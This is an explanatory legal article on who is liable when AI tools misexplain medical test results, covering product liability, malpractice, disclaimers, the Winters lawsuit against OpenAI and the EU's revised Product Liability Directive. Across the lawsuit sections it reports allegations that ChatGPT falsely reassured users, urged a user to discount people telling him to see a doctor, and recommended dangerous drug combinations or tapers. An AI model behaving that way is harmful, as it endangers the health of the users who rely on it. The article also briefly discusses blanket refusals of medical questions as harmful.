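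Under product liability law in most states, a manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product, so the patient has to prove the defect, causation and damage, but not carelessness. Depending on the state's test, a product has a design defect if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a feasible alternative design would have avoided the harm at reasonable cost. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew or could have known about.

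For example, a 58-year-old man's doctor orders a stool test for hidden blood to screen for colon cancer. The result is positive. Most people with a positive result don't have cancer, but guidelines call for a colonoscopy to find out. An AI interpreter tells him that hemorrhoids often cause bleeding and that his result is harmless. He does nothing for six months, until he sees blood. A colonoscopy then finds cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes.

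The explanation was clearly wrong because it left out the one step the result called for. Causation is much harder to prove, since the cancer may already have spread by the day of the test. In a 2017 study of about 70,000 Kaiser Permanente patients with positive stool tests, Douglas Corley and colleagues reported that advanced cancer was not clearly more common when the colonoscopy took place within nine months, but was more common after ten months or longer. Any defendant would cite that finding, and the man's expert would have to explain why his tumor probably grew faster than average.

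State law also affects what a lost chance is worth. Suppose the patient had a more aggressive cancer and died, and experts agree prompt treatment would have given him a 45% chance of survival, which the delay cut to 30%. California requires proof that prompt care would more likely than not have saved him, so his family would lose. Massachusetts compensates for the lost chance itself, so if the full damages were $1 million, his family would receive roughly $150,000 for the lost 15 percentage points.

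### The ordering clinician's duty to follow up

The man's doctor ordered the test and received the result, so she had to make sure he knew he needed a colonoscopy. Posting the result to a portal almost certainly doesn't end that duty. In failure-to-communicate claims, patients typically allege that a clinician overlooked a result, read it but never told them, or told them without making clear that it needed action.

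Immediate release complicates these claims because portal logs record when the patient opened the result. A doctor could use the log to argue that the patient knew about the result. But the log shows only that he saw the word "positive", not that he understood it. The same log may show that the doctor didn't open the result for three weeks.

If a doctor never contacts a patient about a test result, an AI explanation she knew nothing about is a poor excuse. The explanation matters more if she did contact him. Suppose she sent two messages urging a colonoscopy and he replied that a chatbot had told him not to worry. She would have good evidence that she had communicated the result, but she would also know that he had misunderstood it. A careful doctor would probably correct the mistake and record his decision if he still refused.

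She could be liable under any of the three arrangements in the table, though in the first she also sent the explanation.

| Who provided the explanation | Whom he could sue | Main theories | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| His doctor, using a clinician-reviewed draft | The doctor and her employer; possibly the developer | Malpractice; product liability | Whether six months changed the outcome |
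| A hospital's or laboratory's own assistant | The doctor; the hospital or laboratory; possibly the model's supplier | Malpractice; negligent testing or supervision; product liability | What counts as reasonable care in running an assistant |
| A consumer chatbot | The doctor; the developer | Malpractice; negligence, design defect and failure to warn | Whether the answer is a product, and whether he should have relied on it |

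### A draft that the doctor sent

A doctor who sends an AI draft under her own name is probably as responsible for it as if she had written it, including the sentences she didn't edit. If she corrected the greeting but missed the word "harmless", the man would argue that a competent doctor who read the draft alongside a positive result would have noticed the mistake.

Her defense would be stronger if the mistake were hard to spot. For example, the draft might say the man didn't need a colonoscopy because he had a normal one last year, but the hospital had filed another patient's report in his chart. A court would then have to decide how much checking a reasonable doctor does. If the software's log showed that she sent the draft four seconds after opening it, that would hurt her case.

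The developer would argue that it supplied the draft to a professional who knew she had to check it. Drug companies have a similar defense. Under the learned intermediary rule, they can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. It isn't clear that courts would extend the rule to drafting software. Even if they did, the rule might not defeat a claim that the design encouraged doctors to send drafts unread. Stanford built its own tool, so a patient there might have no separate company to sue over the design except the supplier of the underlying model.

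### An assistant that a hospital or laboratory runs

No clinician reads these explanations before the patient does, so the man would have to show that the organization was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the assistant. A laboratory could reply that its duty was to report an accurate result to his doctor, which it did.

Someone harmed by a wrong explanation can probably make their best case under the rule on negligent undertaking. A person or company that volunteers help has to provide it with reasonable care if others rely on it, or if careless help would increase their risk. A laboratory doesn't have to explain results to patients, but once it invites them to ask its assistant what a result means, it will find it harder to argue that it owes them nothing when the answer is wrong.

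Breach would still be difficult to prove because there is no settled standard for these assistants. A laboratory that had never tried its assistant on a positive cancer screening test would be in a weak position, but one that had tried it on hundreds of such results and found no errors could argue that it had been reasonably careful and this failure was rare. The man would also need a record of the conversation. Quest's patients can't reopen a finished chat, so his lawyers might have to get any transcript from the company.

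Suing the supplier of the underlying model would be even harder. Under a common rule in product liability, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective or if the maker played a substantial part in building it into the final product. If the error came from the laboratory's own instructions to the model, neither condition would be met.

### A consumer chatbot

A chatbot's developer is not the man's doctor, so he would probably sue for ordinary negligence and product liability instead of malpractice. The developer could hardly claim that his reliance on the chatbot was unforeseeable, since FindLaw cites a poll in which one in three respondents said they would skip or delay care if AI told them it wasn't necessary.

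In another kind of case, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is less useful against the man with the stool test, because he was the user and had told the chatbot about the result.

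The chat history could help either side. If the patient typed only "positive stool test, what does it mean?", the chatbot's wrong answer is hard to excuse. If he wrote that his doctor wanted a colonoscopy and asked for reasons not to have one, a jury might blame him. In most states the court would reduce his damages by his share of the fault, so a patient who was 20% responsible for a $1 million loss would get $800,000. In Virginia and a few other places, any negligence by the patient could defeat the claim. Juries will probably blame patients more for trusting a chatbot than for trusting a doctor.

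### What disclaimers and terms of use achieve

A disclaimer can help a developer answer a failure-to-warn claim, but only if it warns of the danger that caused the harm. Quest warns users not to change treatment because of its assistant's answers, but that wouldn't cover the man with the stool test, who didn't book a colonoscopy. A warning that the assistant can miss cancer and that a positive screening test always needs follow-up would have been much more relevant.

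Warnings don't excuse every bad design. If a developer could easily make its chatbot recommend follow-up after every positive cancer screening test, the warning "AI can make mistakes" is a poor substitute for doing so.

Terms of use work differently, because they are a contract. They may require private arbitration, cap damages or disclaim liability altogether. Courts don't always enforce such terms when someone has been physically injured. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form that released a hospital from liability for negligence, partly because patients need care and have little power to bargain. A chatbot's users can more easily go elsewhere, so a court might be more willing to enforce its developer's terms. A doctor usually can't rely on those terms, because they protect only the company that wrote them.

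### Whether an answer counts as a product

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. They have been even more reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable for the errors. The court suggested, however, that software that fails to do its job might count as a product.

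The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product because the claims focused on specific design features, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

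Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* resolved. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as explicitly rejecting the argument that software can't be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open, and notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. Both are partly right, because the judge decided only that the claims could go forward.

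The man with the stool test should therefore criticize the chatbot's design rather than the sentence he read. Objecting that it told him the result was harmless sounds like a complaint about a book. It would sound more like a complaint about a product if he said that the chatbot had no safeguard for positive cancer screening tests and never asked whether his doctor had recommended a colonoscopy.

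He would also need to identify a better design. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that developers don't know precisely why a generative model chooses particular words. According to National Law Review, the usual arguments about alternative designs may not fit this situation. But the man wouldn't need to explain the model's inner workings. He could propose a fixed rule that adds a recommendation for follow-up whenever a user reports a positive result, then test whether it works.

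Developers may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. The law fits social media better than chatbots, which generate their own answers. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as "a software-based service". If judges agreed, ChatGPT would fall outside product liability law, though ordinary negligence law would still apply.

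### The lawsuit over Scott Winters's embolism

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. Winters argues that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license, while OpenAI says its chatbot isn't intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The details below are allegations from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has tested them.

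Winters had seen several doctors about bowel and prostate problems before he began asking ChatGPT about his health. He uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and in February 2025 he asked whether his prostate-specific antigen (PSA) results fitted chronic non-bacterial prostatitis, an inflammation of the prostate. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, replied that such levels were "not typically expected" with that condition, asked whether the results were his and offered to help with a treatment plan. His lawyers object that it didn't refer him to a doctor, but they don't seem to claim that the answer was wrong or that it caused his injury.

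In June 2025 Winters began having severe dizzy spells. ChatGPT attributed them to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in his recliner. On 13 July, hours after ChatGPT told him that tenderness in his groin was very likely minor, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, with clots in both lungs. His doctors concluded that immobility had led to the clots. One wrote that he didn't believe Winters had dysautonomia.

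The doctors also thought that smaller clots might have caused some of his earlier symptoms at home. If so, weeks of rest can't explain the first clots, but a doctor might have found and treated them in June. His case would then look more like a delayed diagnosis. OpenAI could point out that an ambulance crew examined him after a dizzy spell on 8 June and said he appeared stable. It could also argue that he ignored people who urged him to see a doctor. His lawyers answer that ChatGPT encouraged him to discount their advice and told him that most people didn't understand his approach to recovery.

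His lawyers also allege that ChatGPT recommended consulting a professional less often as the conversations grew longer and more personal. A permanent label told users that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that they should check important information, but the lawyers call it inadequate. If they can prove that the specific warnings became rarer just as he came to depend on the chatbot, the general label will look like weak protection.

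Winters makes eight claims, including design defect, failure to warn, negligence and invasion of privacy. Several rely on California rules for lawsuits on behalf of people who have died. Winters is alive, but his lawyers can probably correct this mistake. He wants damages and a court order halting OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. He also wants the court to require the products to refuse requests for a diagnosis or treatment in a way that users can't get around. A broad refusal could also cause harm if it stopped a chatbot from telling someone with a potassium level of 6.8 to go to hospital.

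### Other lawsuits against OpenAI

The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes the Winters case as reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Whether it was the first depends on whether advice on combining drugs counts as medical advice. The parents of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose in May 2025, had sued OpenAI over such advice two months earlier. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax with kratom, an herbal drug, on the day of the overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

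In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. None of these suits seems to depend on a misread test result. Advice to reduce a drug is also easier to connect to an injury than a reassuring explanation is, because the patient acted on a specific recommendation.

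Most of the other cases concern mental health. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. A single court in San Francisco will handle their pretrial stages, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. The San Francisco court's rulings on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect the medical cases too.

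These cases also suggest how OpenAI would defend a claim over a test result. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT coached him. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that his risk factors predated his use of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In a delayed-cancer case, the company would probably search the patient's chat history for advice to see a doctor, and a clear recommendation to have a colonoscopy would help its defense more than 100 general reminders would.

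### Whether a chatbot can practice medicine without a license

California bans anyone without a medical license from practicing medicine, which includes diagnosing and treating illness. Winters's lawyers use this ban to support a negligence claim. Under a California rule of evidence, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. The defendant must then prove it took reasonable care. The presumption would spare patients much of the argument about what reasonable care means for a chatbot.

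The court would first have to decide that a company practices medicine when its software answers a question. General information about stool tests is surely legal, since books and websites provide it. Telling a particular man that hemorrhoids caused his positive result is much closer to a diagnosis. Even if OpenAI needed a license for that, the man would have to prove that the answer caused his injury.

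Winters's lawyers also rely on AB 489, California's ban on AI products that pose as licensed professionals. The law took effect about six months after his embolism, so it may not apply. The lawyers stress ChatGPT's confident, clinical tone, but that may not amount to implying that a licensed human wrote the answers.

State medical boards license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so both, or neither, could regulate an AI interpreter that diagnoses. Some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

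### Whether developers should answer for safety

Vaidya reported that health care provider groups, in comments to FDA in October 2026, argued that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument has considerable merit, since a small clinic can't inspect a model's training or run it on thousands of test cases, and may not know when a supplier has changed the model. If clinicians bear all the liability, developers have less reason to fix errors that only they can find.

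But developers don't control everything that happens to a patient. A hospital decides which records the model can read, and a doctor decides whether to read a draft before sending it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar point about human review in its comments. It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for the failures it could reasonably have prevented. The developer would then be responsible for a model that routinely calls positive cancer tests harmless, and the doctor for sending such a message unread. On that view, the groups are right about testing the product, but doctors would still have a duty to follow up.

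State courts mostly decide who compensates an injured patient, and contracts between hospitals and suppliers may shift the cost afterward, so FDA can't settle liability by itself. Stricter federal review could even protect developers from some lawsuits. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), patients generally can't use state law to argue that a device with full premarket approval should have had a different design or warning. Most Class II devices don't get this protection, so it would apply to AI interpreters only if FDA required full approval for them.

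### Complaints as a sign of future claims

Doctors have also worried that the immediate release of test results would itself lead to more lawsuits. Dambrino, Domenico and colleagues (2023), in *Unsolicited Patient Complaints Following the 21st Century Cures Act Information-Blocking Rule*, looked for early signs of this in patient complaints at Vanderbilt. They counted 8,495 complaints about physicians between January 2020 and June 2022. The median monthly rate was 0.81 per 1,000 patient encounters before the hospital began immediate release and 0.83 afterward.

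The researchers concluded from complaint rates that a large rise in malpractice claims is unlikely, because physicians who attract more complaints also tend to face more claims. A smaller rise is possible, since the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 0.12 complaints per 1,000 encounters, or about 15%. Complaints about reaching physicians rose from 12.4% to 14.0% of the total, a borderline result. One patient described a terrifying weekend after reading a finding and being unable to reach the doctor.

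Claims data were not yet available, because malpractice claims often take years to file and resolve. The study also covered only one academic hospital, and it ended five months before the release of ChatGPT. Complaints may be a particularly poor guide to harm from false reassurance, because patients may at first be satisfied with a wrong explanation, as the man with the stool test would have been for six months.

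### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, resolves some questions that American courts are still debating. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, and a manufacturer can't use its terms of use to exclude liability. Compensation covers physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, so a patient who became ill after an AI interpreter wrongly told her she had cancer might have a claim.

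The man with the stool test would still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If he presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the developer can try to rebut this. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if he shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help him show what went wrong inside the model, but would help less with whether his cancer had already spread, which is mainly a medical question.

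A developer might argue that a wrong explanation is just information, which is not a product under the directive. In a 2021 case, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. But an AI interpreter's main function, unlike a newspaper's, is to produce correct explanations, so a court could reasonably treat a dangerous answer as a failure of the software, though this is untested.

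The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Germany's government approved its draft law in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left the status of software unclear. But a substantial update can count as a new product, so a chatbot launched in 2025 could come under the new rules after a major upgrade in 2027.

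The directive doesn't cover a doctor's own negligence, which remains a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Great Britain still has its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old European rules and may not cover software supplied without a physical product. A British patient might therefore have to prove negligence in a case where a French patient could rely on strict liability.
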